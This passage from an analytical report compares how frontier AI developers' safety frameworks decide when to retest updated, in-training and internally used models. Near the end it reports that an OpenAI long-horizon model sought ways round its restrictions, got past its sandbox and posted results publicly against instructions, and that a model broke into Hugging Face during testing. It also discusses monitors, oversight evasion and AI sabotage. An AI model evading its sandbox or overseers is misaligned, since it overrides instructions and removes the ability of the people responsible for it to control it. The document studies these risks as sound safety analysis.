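The choice of reference model can also decide the result. According to the model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind built the model on Gemini 3 Flash but compared its dangerous capabilities with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had fully tested. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the new model scored 72.1%, more than double Gemini 3 Flash's 33.6% but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1%. Comparing it with the stronger model makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an earlier safety result still applies,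 but it hides a large improvement within the Flash line.

### Alert thresholds as the safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes an alert threshold that Google sets a little below a Critical Capability Level. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

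Suppose staff score models from 0 to 100 on how much they help someone make a biological weapon, with an alert threshold of 65 and a critical level of 80. A model that scores 64 raises no alert. If the best score rises by three points a month, a later model will reach 80 in a little over five months, so testing every four months gives a warning in time. If it rises by six points a month, a later model will reach 80 in less than three months, before the next round of tests. Google therefore says that it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

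Nobody outside Google can do this calculation for a real model. The card describes testing "at a fixed cadence" and after a significant jump in capability, but neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 of the framework gives the interval between tests. Google also places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which suggests a narrow buffer and makes the interval more important.

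When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. After Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, staff also ran additional cyberattack tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This extra testing is sensible because a model above the alert threshold has already used up part of the buffer, but Google does not promise such testing in the framework.

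Version 3.1 also lets staff respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. In version 3.0, Google suggested adding further capability assessments in a similar situation. Raising a threshold is reasonable if the alert came too early, but staff then need to know how far the model is from the critical level. Anthropic abandoned its 6x buffer because it could not measure such distances well.

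Tracked levels have no alert thresholds, so a model could pass the tracked level for evading oversight between two full assessments without earlier warning.

### Two invented updates

The same imaginary test shows how version 3.1 can lead to the opposite result from a compute rule. The critical level is again 80, and both updates come from the foundational run of a model that staff have already assessed.

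Update A follows a long period of reinforcement learning. Its average score on general benchmarks rises from 50% to 75%, and staff estimate that its effective compute is 7x that of the last fully assessed version. That version scored 20 on the weapons test. Update A scores 30 on a light version of the test.

Update B is a minor revision. Its average on general benchmarks rises from 75% to 77%, and its effective compute is 1.2x that of the last assessed version. That version scored 74 on the weapons test, and the light test puts update B at 79.

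| Rule | Update A: large gain, far from danger | Update B: small gain, close to danger |
|---|---|---|
| 6x effective compute (2024) | Test | No test |
| Version 2.0, "exceptional increase" | Probably test | No test until the next regular round |
| Version 3.0, "material increase" | New risk assessment, though staff may skip some steps | Depends on whether two points are material |
| Version 3.1, material increase that could undermine the justification | Probably no full assessment | Full assessment, if staff count the gain as material |

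Update A is clearly a material improvement, but Google accepted the earlier version because it scored far below 80, and that reason still applies because the new version is 50 points short. Update B has hardly changed in general ability, but it is now one point from the critical level instead of six. The test's error could be larger than one point, so Google can no longer rely on its argument for accepting the earlier version.

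Version 3.1 does not clearly require a full assessment of update B. The main text sets two separate conditions, and someone eager to release the update could argue that two points on general benchmarks are not a material gain, whatever the weapons test shows. The glossary supports a more cautious reading, because it defines a material capability increase partly by whether the gain could undermine the justification. Its example is a version that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not reached. On that reading, staff should judge the size of a gain by how close the model already was to a critical level.

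If staff know how dangerous the earlier model was, version 3.1 of the framework makes better use of expert time than a rule based on compute, because it sends update B to the experts but not update A.

The compute rule is safer if the earlier tests were wrong. Suppose testers failed to draw out the full ability of update A's predecessor, which should have scored 60 instead of 20. A light test with the same weakness would understate update A's ability too, and staff would again conclude that it was far from danger. A rule based on a 6x rise would still require full tests, and testers with better methods might then find the mistake.

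### Dangerous skills that general benchmarks miss

An average of general benchmark scores can hide a large gain in one skill, as could Anthropic's weighted mix of datasets. Staff can catch such a gain by looking at each score separately, but only if at least one benchmark covers the skill.

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that dangerous capabilities can change unevenly in a single update. The model did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on a range of general benchmarks, but in tests of manipulation its largest measured effect on people's beliefs was the same. Its average score on RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on AI research tasks, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently, while its results on tests of stealth were similar to before. Staff found this pattern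 by running a full evaluation and could not have worked it out from the general scores.

A specialised model is even more likely to go unevaluated. If Google trained a small model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else, the model would not count as a frontier model, because Google's definition depends on general capabilities. The automatic assessment would not apply, and the material change test would be optional.

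The light early warning tests could solve much of this problem because they measure dangerous skills directly, but Google says only that staff "may" run them. The tests include automated benchmarks, and Google could promise to run at least those on every version it plans to release, which would take little work compared with a study by experts. Automated tests would still miss some skills, such as guiding a novice through difficult laboratory work.

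Google also ties the material change test to new post-training runs. Like OpenAI's test, it therefore does not cover better scaffolding for a model that is already public. Staff might learn of such an improvement through monitoring after release, but Google does not say how large an improvement would lead to new tests.

### Google as the judge of its own reasoning

Whether a capability gain undermines a justification depends on the content of that justification, which Google wrote itself. The people preparing a release have an incentive to conclude that the earlier justification still holds, because otherwise they would face more work and perhaps a delay. Google assigns some decisions about risk to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying which body that is.

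The GovAI team member criticises this part of the framework as thin. Google does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree, and it does not commit to involving outside experts at any particular point. These omissions are especially important for the material change test, because a decision that no full assessment is necessary may leave only the general benchmark scores and an opinion about them, without the assessment results that someone could later examine.

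A justification can also fail while the model stays the same. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, it may consider that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, so its own release would add little risk. If the other company then fixes its safeguards, Google's argument becomes weaker. The material change test would not detect this, because only a gain in capability triggers it. Google says it may update its risk assessments in response to monitoring after release, but it does not promise to do so in a case like this.

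The test gets harder to apply as models become more dangerous. Below a critical level, Google can argue that a model lacks the skills to cause serious harm, and staff can check this against test scores. Above that level, the argument must rest largely on safeguards such as monitoring and blocking users. Staff must then judge whether those safeguards are still adequate for a more capable model, and general benchmarks are little help with that. Version 3.1 has only one critical level for cyberattacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that has reached either has no higher level to trigger. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each of its risks.

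Google may soon have to make judgments of this kind. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, it said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information and the tracked level for evading oversight. Later versions of Argon may therefore be close to several thresholds at once, so even small gains in capability could matter.

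Mowshowitz observes that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The three leading developers' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Google could answer part of this complaint without going back to a compute target. Each time it accepts a model's risks, it could write down in advance which result from the next version would overturn its reasoning, such as a score above 60 on a particular test.

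## Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft promises to screen its most advanced models at least every six months, and xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. Amazon and Meta set no interval. All four companies have rules about updated models, but most of these rules depend on words such as "major" and "material".

In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks and found that nine, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, gave concrete timelines for when and how often developers must test their models. Those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. METR's count is generous because it includes Amazon, which states the stages at which it tests but no interval. The count is also out of date, since Microsoft, Meta and xAI revised their frameworks in 2026. xAI has added a timetable, and Microsoft has dropped one of its two.

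### Microsoft's screening test

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it a year later. (OpenAI's newer document has the same title.) In both versions, staff first run a "leading indicator assessment", which screens a model with benchmarks of general ability. If the model shows "frontier capabilities", they run a deeper assessment that tests directly for dangerous capabilities, using fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding to bring out what the model can do. They then rate each capability low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating means further review and stronger protection before deployment.

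The benchmarks cover six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning with tools. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This avoids the trouble Anthropic had with quick tests that its models nearly always passed. But staff have to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve, and they can't compare a score on a new benchmark with last year's results unless they test the old model on it too.

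General benchmarks can also miss a narrow dangerous skill. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it intended to screen more directly for dangerous capabilities as tests improved, and repeated this almost verbatim in 2026.

The two versions differ most in which models they cover. In 2025, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities" or expected to have them, and any model whose pretraining took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In 2026, Microsoft replaced these conditions with "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gave the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws as examples.

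An outsider can check the new scope more easily because it no longer depends on what staff hoped or expected. But those laws rely heavily on training compute, so a small model that staff had optimised for outstanding software engineering would have met the 2025 condition but could fall outside the 2026 scope.

Microsoft also added a rule for fine-tuning its own or another company's model. Staff must screen the result if fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If they don't know how much compute the other company used, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For a base model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that is one-sixth of the limit that would apply if staff knew the figure.

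A third of the original training compute is still a lot of fine-tuning. The science and maths fine-tuning in the survey by Davidson and colleagues took only about 10%, so if Microsoft fine-tuned another company's model by the same amount, this rule would not require screening.

Microsoft screens the models its framework covers during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. It added the post-training stage in 2026, which makes sense now that so much improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Covered models also "undergo leading indicator assessment at least every six months" to measure gains from fine-tuning and new tools. These assessments can therefore pick up improvements from better scaffolding for a model that is already public, a change that Google DeepMind's test for a material change does not cover.

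The framework is less clear about which screening results should lead to deeper tests. The 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as "a significant jump in performance beyond the existing capability frontier" in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. A model slightly better than every competitor at four abilities qualified, but one that only matched the best competitor at all six did not, however dangerous that competitor was. The 2026 version keeps the term but drops the definition. It therefore no longer excludes models that only match the frontier, but it also gives staff no stated standard for when to run deeper tests.

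Microsoft used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months as well. Now it does so only "if there are material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". Its examples include significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability and giving customers the ability to fine-tune the model, which can make the model riskier before anyone has changed it. Microsoft says in its change log that it adjusted the schedule "to align with emerging industry standards", but it doesn't name those standards.

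After a model's first deeper assessment, later screenings may not reliably trigger another. For example, the six-month screening might show that new tools have made a public model much better at software engineering. Most people would call this a material change to its risk profile, but Microsoft doesn't specify whether better screening scores are enough to count as one, or who decides.

### What Amazon counts as a major update

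Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least annually and update it "as necessary", so leaving the text unchanged would not break the promise.

Amazon has no screening step and evaluates every new frontier model it develops, however little the model improves on the last one. It runs these evaluations during training and before deployment, using automated benchmarks, expert testers and, where useful, trials that compare people working with and without the model. Staff look for the outer limit of the model's dangerous capabilities and then test whether the safeguards are adequate. However, the main text does not define "frontier model", so Amazon has some room to decide which models it must evaluate.

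Amazon promises to test models already in use again "prior to any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". It gives no examples of such updates and no threshold for "major" or "meaningfully". In a filing with the OECD, Amazon used "materially" instead of "meaningfully", which suggests that it does not attach a precise meaning to either word.

The word "could" is the most useful in the sentence because it means the duty to test can apply before staff have shown that an update made the model more capable. For example, retraining a model on a large collection of computer code could plausibly make it better at hacking, so staff who plan to do this should test for that improvement even if nobody has measured one. OpenAI's rule on "unexpectedly significant" improvements lacks this advantage.

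The word "major", by contrast, could narrow the trigger. A short round of fine-tuning could greatly improve a model's grasp of virology, but a product team might regard it as routine because it took two days and changed nothing that most customers would notice. It would be sensible to judge whether an update is major by its possible effect on capability, but then "major" adds little to "meaningfully enhance". Amazon does not say whether it meant something else, such as the size of the training run or a new version number.

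The phrase "underlying capabilities" is similarly unclear about tools. If Amazon connects a model to software that lets it run code and search for flaws, customers can do more with it even though the model itself hasn't changed. Amazon doesn't specify whether this counts as a change in underlying capabilities, and its OECD filing, which refers to "model capabilities", doesn't clarify this.

### Meta's definition of frontier AI

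Meta applies its framework only to models it defines as frontier AI, so the definition works as a first trigger. The *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It did not cover a Meta model that only equalled a competitor's best, even if both were dangerous. This definition could exclude every model made by a company behind the leaders.

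Meta replaced that document in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. Frontier AI now means a new or substantially modified general-purpose model, developed for deployment, that meets either of two conditions:

1. In at least one risk area (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of human control), the model is "reasonably likely to be more capable" than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is reasonably likely to equal a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
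2. Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The new definition is much broader. A model can qualify by improving on Meta's own earlier models, even if it is well behind the best competing models. It can also qualify by matching a model already found dangerous, and this criterion matters more over time. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 reached the framework's "high risk" level before safeguards. A later general-purpose model only as capable as Muse Spark 1.1 should therefore count as frontier AI.

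Meta's compute condition has the same limit as the one Microsoft used in 2025, 10²⁶ operations, but it counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed Meta's limit, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not Microsoft's, which counted only pretraining.

Before developing a model, Meta's staff predict what it will be able to do and choose a group of comparable models, including other companies' models. They track whether the new model meets these expectations and whether it has skills that could help an attacker, and use the results "as triggers for further evaluations as capabilities develop". Meta also "typically" repeats evaluations "as a Frontier AI model nears or completes training". It has no fixed set of tests, and "typically" allows exceptions to these late evaluations.

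Meta gives numerical thresholds for some of the steps from simple tests to harder ones. In cybersecurity, staff give a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it succeeds at least once on 75% or more of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and tests it on realistic networks and software. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would reach this threshold, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 75%. For loss of control, one sign that leads to harder tests is the ability to complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

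After release, the closest thing to a change trigger is Meta's rule on when to publish a new preparedness report, since that report must contain evaluation results. Besides models pretrained from scratch, Meta's list covers:

- a significant update that uses substantially more computing resources than the total for the last version with a published report
- a version that has crossed a risk threshold
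- a significant change that materially increases capability in a risk area, such as new tools, new scaffolding or the ability to handle images or sound

Meta qualifies the list with "as appropriate", but the last item covers changes that a compute rule would miss. Muse Spark Contemplating, for example, adds several cooperating agents when the model answers a question. Meta evaluated this version separately in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* and found that it stayed at the same risk levels as Muse Spark.

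Meta treats smaller changes very differently. It presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves a model at the same risk level, even if it increases capability in a dangerous area. Suppose a model solves 70% of the simple hacking challenges in its best category, and a small round of fine-tuning raises this to 78%, which is above Meta's alarm threshold. If staff consider the fine-tuning non-material, the framework does not clearly require them to run the challenges again.

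Several such changes could also add up. Meta counts computing resources from the last version with a published report, so compute accumulates across updates. It gives no such starting point for capability, so a series of small gains might never count as material. The same could happen under Google DeepMind's rule.

Meta softened some consequences as it widened the scope. In its summary table, the measure for a critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for a high risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But Meta also lowered the threshold for those ratings. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it generally only has to contribute substantially to one.

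### Whether xAI has a change trigger

In December 2025, xAI had set limits that a model's test results had to meet, but had not stated when a changed model needed new tests. xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

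These levels measure a model's behaviour and do little to track its ability. Suppose a model and its much stronger successor each answer 4% of restricted questions. Both pass, although the successor's answers may be far more useful to someone making a weapon. xAI also named benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill, such as a test of practical virology, but set no acceptance levels for them.

xAI described both acceptance levels as criteria for "system deployment", which implies that staff had to test a model before deploying it. xAI did not say whether an updated version of Grok, its chatbot, counted as a new deployment. It promised to "re-assess the cyber misuse risks in future releases", but did not extend this promise to minor updates.

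The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June, contains optional change triggers. xAI promises the full assessment "at least once a year" and "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations at appropriate trigger points". These "may include" the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and any reason to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has materially changed.

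Because the passage uses "may" in both places, xAI could release an update without a new evaluation and still comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a firmer commitment about similar events.

A year is also a long time between full assessments. At the growth rate Anthropic reported, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would rise eightfold in a year. xAI should evaluate new models before release in any case, but updates to an existing model could account for some of that growth.

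The 2026 sections on assessing and accepting risk omit the two numerical levels. xAI instead promises to consider all the evidence, with a margin of safety, when judging whether risks are acceptable. This lets it consider capability as well as refusals, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a level that xAI set in advance.

### The four triggers compared

| Part of the trigger | Microsoft, 2026 | Amazon, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | xAI, 2026 |
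|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The base model for fine-tuning; the deployed model for deeper tests | The deployed model | Meta's existing models, the most advanced models, or one already found dangerous; for added compute, the last version with a published report | Not stated |
| Measure of change | Legal scope and fine-tuning compute for screening; risk profile for repeating deeper tests | Underlying capabilities | Capability in risk areas, or compute | An update, an incident, riskier use, or a weaker basis for accepting risk |
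| Size that counts | More than a third of base compute; "material" | "Major" and "meaningfully" | "More capable"; 10²⁶ operations in total; "materially" | Not stated for updates; "materially" for riskier use and a weaker basis |
| Model states covered | Four stages up to deployment, then every six months | Training, before deployment, and before major updates | Development, near the end of training, and release | Training, before public release, and after deployment |
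| What follows | Screening, then deeper tests if the model shows frontier capabilities | Capability and safeguard tests | Evaluations and a published report | Optional smaller evaluations; a full assessment each year |

An example shows how these rules differ. Suppose each company fine-tunes its own public model on chemistry, using 2% of the compute used for the original training. General benchmark scores barely change, and the company releases the result as a minor version.

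Microsoft gives "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities" as a reason for deeper tests, so it should test the new version if the earlier one had a deeper assessment. Amazon should test the new version if staff consider the update major. Meta should test it if the gain in chemistry is material, but staff may not know that until they have tested for it. xAI may test the new version or wait for the yearly assessment, unless its rule on public releases applies.

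### What the silences mean

A company that tests every release doesn't need to define a significant change. It would test the chemistry update simply because the update was about to be released. So if a framework doesn't specify a size of change, the company could be following a stricter rule than any of the triggers in the table, or it could have made no commitment at all.

xAI's framework appears to require an evaluation before a new model is released, but perhaps not before an update. The best evidence for a stricter rule is its statement that evaluations are "a precondition for release of our models for public use". "Our models" could include every updated version, in which case the optional trigger points would only add further checks. But the first of those trigger points is "the release of an updated model", and there would be little reason to list it as an occasion when xAI may evaluate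 if evaluation were already compulsory for every update. xAI could remove the doubt by stating that the precondition applies to updated versions.

Amazon is clearer about new models. It promises to test the capabilities and safeguards of all its frontier models before deployment, so the missing threshold doesn't matter for them. For updates, Amazon makes testing depend on a change in the model but doesn't specify how large the change must be. That omission can't be read as a promise to test every update.

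Amazon and Meta set no testing interval, which is harder to excuse because even a strict rule to test every release would miss better scaffolding for a model that is already public. Amazon promises evaluations "on an ongoing basis", and Meta promises to update a report promptly if circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. Either promise could lead to new tests in such a case, but neither sets a deadline that outsiders could use to judge whether the tests were late.

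## Whether checkpoints in training and internally used models count

Most of the triggers described so far depend on a release or on an update to a public model. But a developer may hold a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. In the meantime, the model passes through a series of training checkpoints, and the developer's own staff often use it for real work.

An early edition of METR's survey found that the first frameworks typically scheduled tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. "Before deployment" is ambiguous, because staff may start using a model long before customers do.

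### What can go wrong before release

Someone can steal a model's weights before the developer releases it. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Its examples of the latter were a stolen model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes on its own during internal use. If a developer finishes training a model in March but first tests it in August, a dangerous model may go five months with too little protection.

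Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if any version of it produced during training was dangerous, even one from before staff had trained it to refuse harmful requests. The company thought someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo the refusal training by fine-tuning it for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Employees can misuse a model too, and developers disagree about how much this matters. Google considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against insider misuse at its current thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what even their chief executives can do with models that can automate AI research, and it warns that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public products.

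The model itself may also cause harm. Anthropic thinks sabotage by AI is, for now, mainly a risk inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. In that case, testing the successor before release may be too late, because the earlier model may have helped write the tests. OpenAI worries similarly about models that are good at hacking and can work alone for long periods. If one got past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI could lose its ability to track every other risk.

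Unfinished models are hard to test, and developers train many experimental models that nobody will ever use for serious work. Fully testing them all would take experts away from the few that matter, so a framework needs a way to choose which checkpoints and internal models to test.

### Testing a model partway through training

Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to test a model after each 4x increase in compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". Anthropic recognised that a checkpoint could look weaker than the finished model, because it had not yet been through every stage of fine-tuning and because performance might not rise in step with compute during a run. For example, a model can improve quickly towards the end of pretraining, when developers often make smaller and smaller adjustments to it.

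Anthropic promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and relied on the safety buffer to cover the remaining error. It expected to improve the method later, perhaps by adjusting the difficulty of the tasks or by giving each checkpoint the full fine-tuning. Adjusting the tasks requires staff to know how much the finished model will gain, which is what they are trying to find out. Full fine-tuning takes longer, and if training continues in the meantime, the model moves further from the checkpoint that staff are testing.

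The policy also set out what would happen if a checkpoint raised the alarm:

1. If the protections for the next safety level were ready, staff would activate them before training continued.
2. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would pause the run and analyse the risk.
3. If the model turned out to be close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its protections in place.
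4. If the model had already passed into the next level, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior executives would then decide whether to delete them.

Under its 2.x policies, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so staff would have known when a model met the 4x condition. They would still have needed to test the checkpoint for dangerous capabilities. Version 3.4 has no rule on when to test a model that is still in training.

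OpenAI also promised in its 2023 beta to run tests during training. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that testers would fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities and test it with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards are more useful for a checkpoint, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on forecasts instead. If forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint" and apply the framework to it. With a good forecast, staff can test a dangerous model before its compute has grown by a set multiple. But if they underestimate a model, they have no reason to select a checkpoint, whereas the beta framework called for tests whenever compute grew by more than 2x, even if nobody expected them to find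 anything.

### Internal agents in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's 2025 framework can also apply to a model the company never plans to release, because it covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. A model that staff use only to answer questions isn't an agent, but the framework could still cover it under its general test if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

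Zach Stein-Perlman thought this was a great improvement on the beta, which he felt had only one, "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the prominence of risks from misaligned models in internal use, but called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". The safeguards OpenAI requires before release give his complaint some support.

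| Level a model has reached | What OpenAI requires before any release |
|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls |
| High, cyberattacks | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls |
| Critical, any of the three | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

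The requirement for self-improvement looks weak, because OpenAI's guidelines for the High level ask only for security controls, even though a model at that level would mainly affect the company itself. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. For cyberattacks, the framework doesn't define "large-scale", so a trial in which a few researchers give a model wide access to company systems might not need the extra safeguards.

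OpenAI's requirements are stricter for the Critical level. Even models "forecasted to reach" it need additional safeguards during development. According to its August announcement, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools once it had determined that the model might be at the Critical level, before it reached a final conclusion.

### Why Google may not know what an internal model can do

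Google separates ordinary internal deployment from "high-risk internal deployment", in which employees use a model for work that could enable severe threats, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If a model has reached one of Google's thresholds for AI research or for evading oversight, employees may use it this way only after the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For the critical levels, staff must also write a safety case.

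That rule on internal use is stronger than OpenAI's, but it works only if Google knows that the model has reached a threshold. Google's critical capability assessment, which would show this, is due before the first external deployment. A model might finish training in January, start automating research inside the company in February and go on sale in June. The assessment would be due before the June release, so staff could start high-risk work in February before running the tests that determine whether they need approval.

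Google also promises to manage risks "as appropriate" throughout development, but its material change assessments are designed for updated versions. A model from a new foundational run has no earlier assessment to update.

Google's exemption for low-risk external releases rests on a cautious assumption that Google could also apply to high-risk internal work. Staff doing that work would then have to treat an untested model as though it had reached the relevant threshold.

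Testing a model before internal use couldn't settle every case. A model reaches Google's first critical level for AI research when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can observe this only after internal use has sped up progress. A similar problem affects one of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement, a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. The other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, could appear earlier.

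For misuse, Google requires safeguards such as monitoring and account controls only before external deployment. Its separate requirement for security against theft does apply to internal models, but Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if it considers that adequate. Neither kind of threshold requires Google to add deployment safeguards before it continues to develop a model.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

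Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of an internal model "within 30 days of determining" that the model could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that those risks significantly exceed those of every model for which it has already published such an analysis. Like the rule for public models, this rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis but does not require testing.

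Risk is a sensible measure for internal models because what they can access matters as much as how capable they are. A model that can change training code is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only answers questions. But risk is even harder to compare than capability, since staff must also judge how well monitoring and access controls work.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic determines on 10 June that it meets the conditions, the analysis is due on 10 July, more than four months after internal use began. A slower review therefore gives Anthropic more time, and if Anthropic never makes a determination, no analysis is due. Anthropic has good reasons to look for these risks anyway, but an outsider who knew when staff began using a model still couldn't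 tell whether an analysis was late.

The regular Risk Reports partly make up for this. They cover internal models that Anthropic has determined pose significantly greater risks than the models in a previous report. At a minimum, these include "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". That minimum is firmer than the rest of the rule because it depends on what a model is doing. The report must cover a model used this way even if Anthropic decides that the risk has grown only slightly.

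The words "large-scale" and "fully" still narrow the minimum considerably. For example, a model might choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, while a researcher glances at each plan and approves it. Most of the risk would be the same as without the researcher, but the work would arguably not be fully autonomous. Anthropic would then have to include the model only if it determined that the risk was significantly greater.

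Timing also limits the Risk Reports, because an internal model, like a public one, can go about seven months before its first report. Anthropic promises to discuss in retrospect whether its decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between reports still seem reasonable. That should make staff more careful, but the discussion happens after they have started using the model.

Neither rule covers an internal model solely because it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. This is reasonable for ordinary misuse, because the public can't use internal models. But someone who stole the model could use it, and Anthropic's 2023 policy treated theft as a reason to test models before release.

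Anthropic could supply the missing deadline by promising to make its determination within, say, 30 days of first giving a model access to research systems. It could keep the work manageable by limiting the promise to models that can run code or change other models.

| Framework | Model still in training | Model in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests at every 4x jump, with a pause if the alarm goes off and protections are not ready | Tests every three months; stricter safeguards for dangerous models apply to internal use too |
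| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No testing rule | Published analysis within 30 days of a determination; inclusion in Risk Reports for some models |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A checkpoint, if forecasts suggest severe risk | Tests of significant agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Checks of various checkpoints after post-training | Approval of high-risk uses, if the model has reached certain thresholds |

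### The incidents and pauses of 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Only a limited group had been using it, under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it got past the limits of its sandbox and posted results on a public website, although staff had told it to post them only on an internal channel.

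OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company said that tests designed for shorter tasks may not show what a model does over many hours, and that a series of acceptable steps can add up to something staff would never have approved. A stricter trigger would probably not have helped, because the same tests would have missed the problem even if OpenAI had run them earlier or more often.

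OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is modest evidence, because the safeguards were designed in response to failures like these. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following several weeks.

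OpenAI takes the episode as support for deploying models in small steps, and limited use did reveal something the tests had not. But the internal trial was itself a test, and people outside the company had already seen and used its results by the time OpenAI withdrew them.

Frameworks also tend to overlook the risks of testing, which they usually treat as the safe step before the dangerous ones. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was testing it, when it was neither on sale nor doing everyday work for staff. OpenAI's tests can be riskier than ordinary use because the testers use a model that almost never refuses, to find out what an attacker could do. A trigger that requires more tests therefore also increases the need for secure places to run them.

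After the attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI linked the slowdown to the attack and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level.

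OpenAI's new monitoring works much faster than any evaluation. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Monitoring can stop an attack in progress, but it doesn't measure how capable a model is before staff give the model access to tools.

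### Safety cases before training continues

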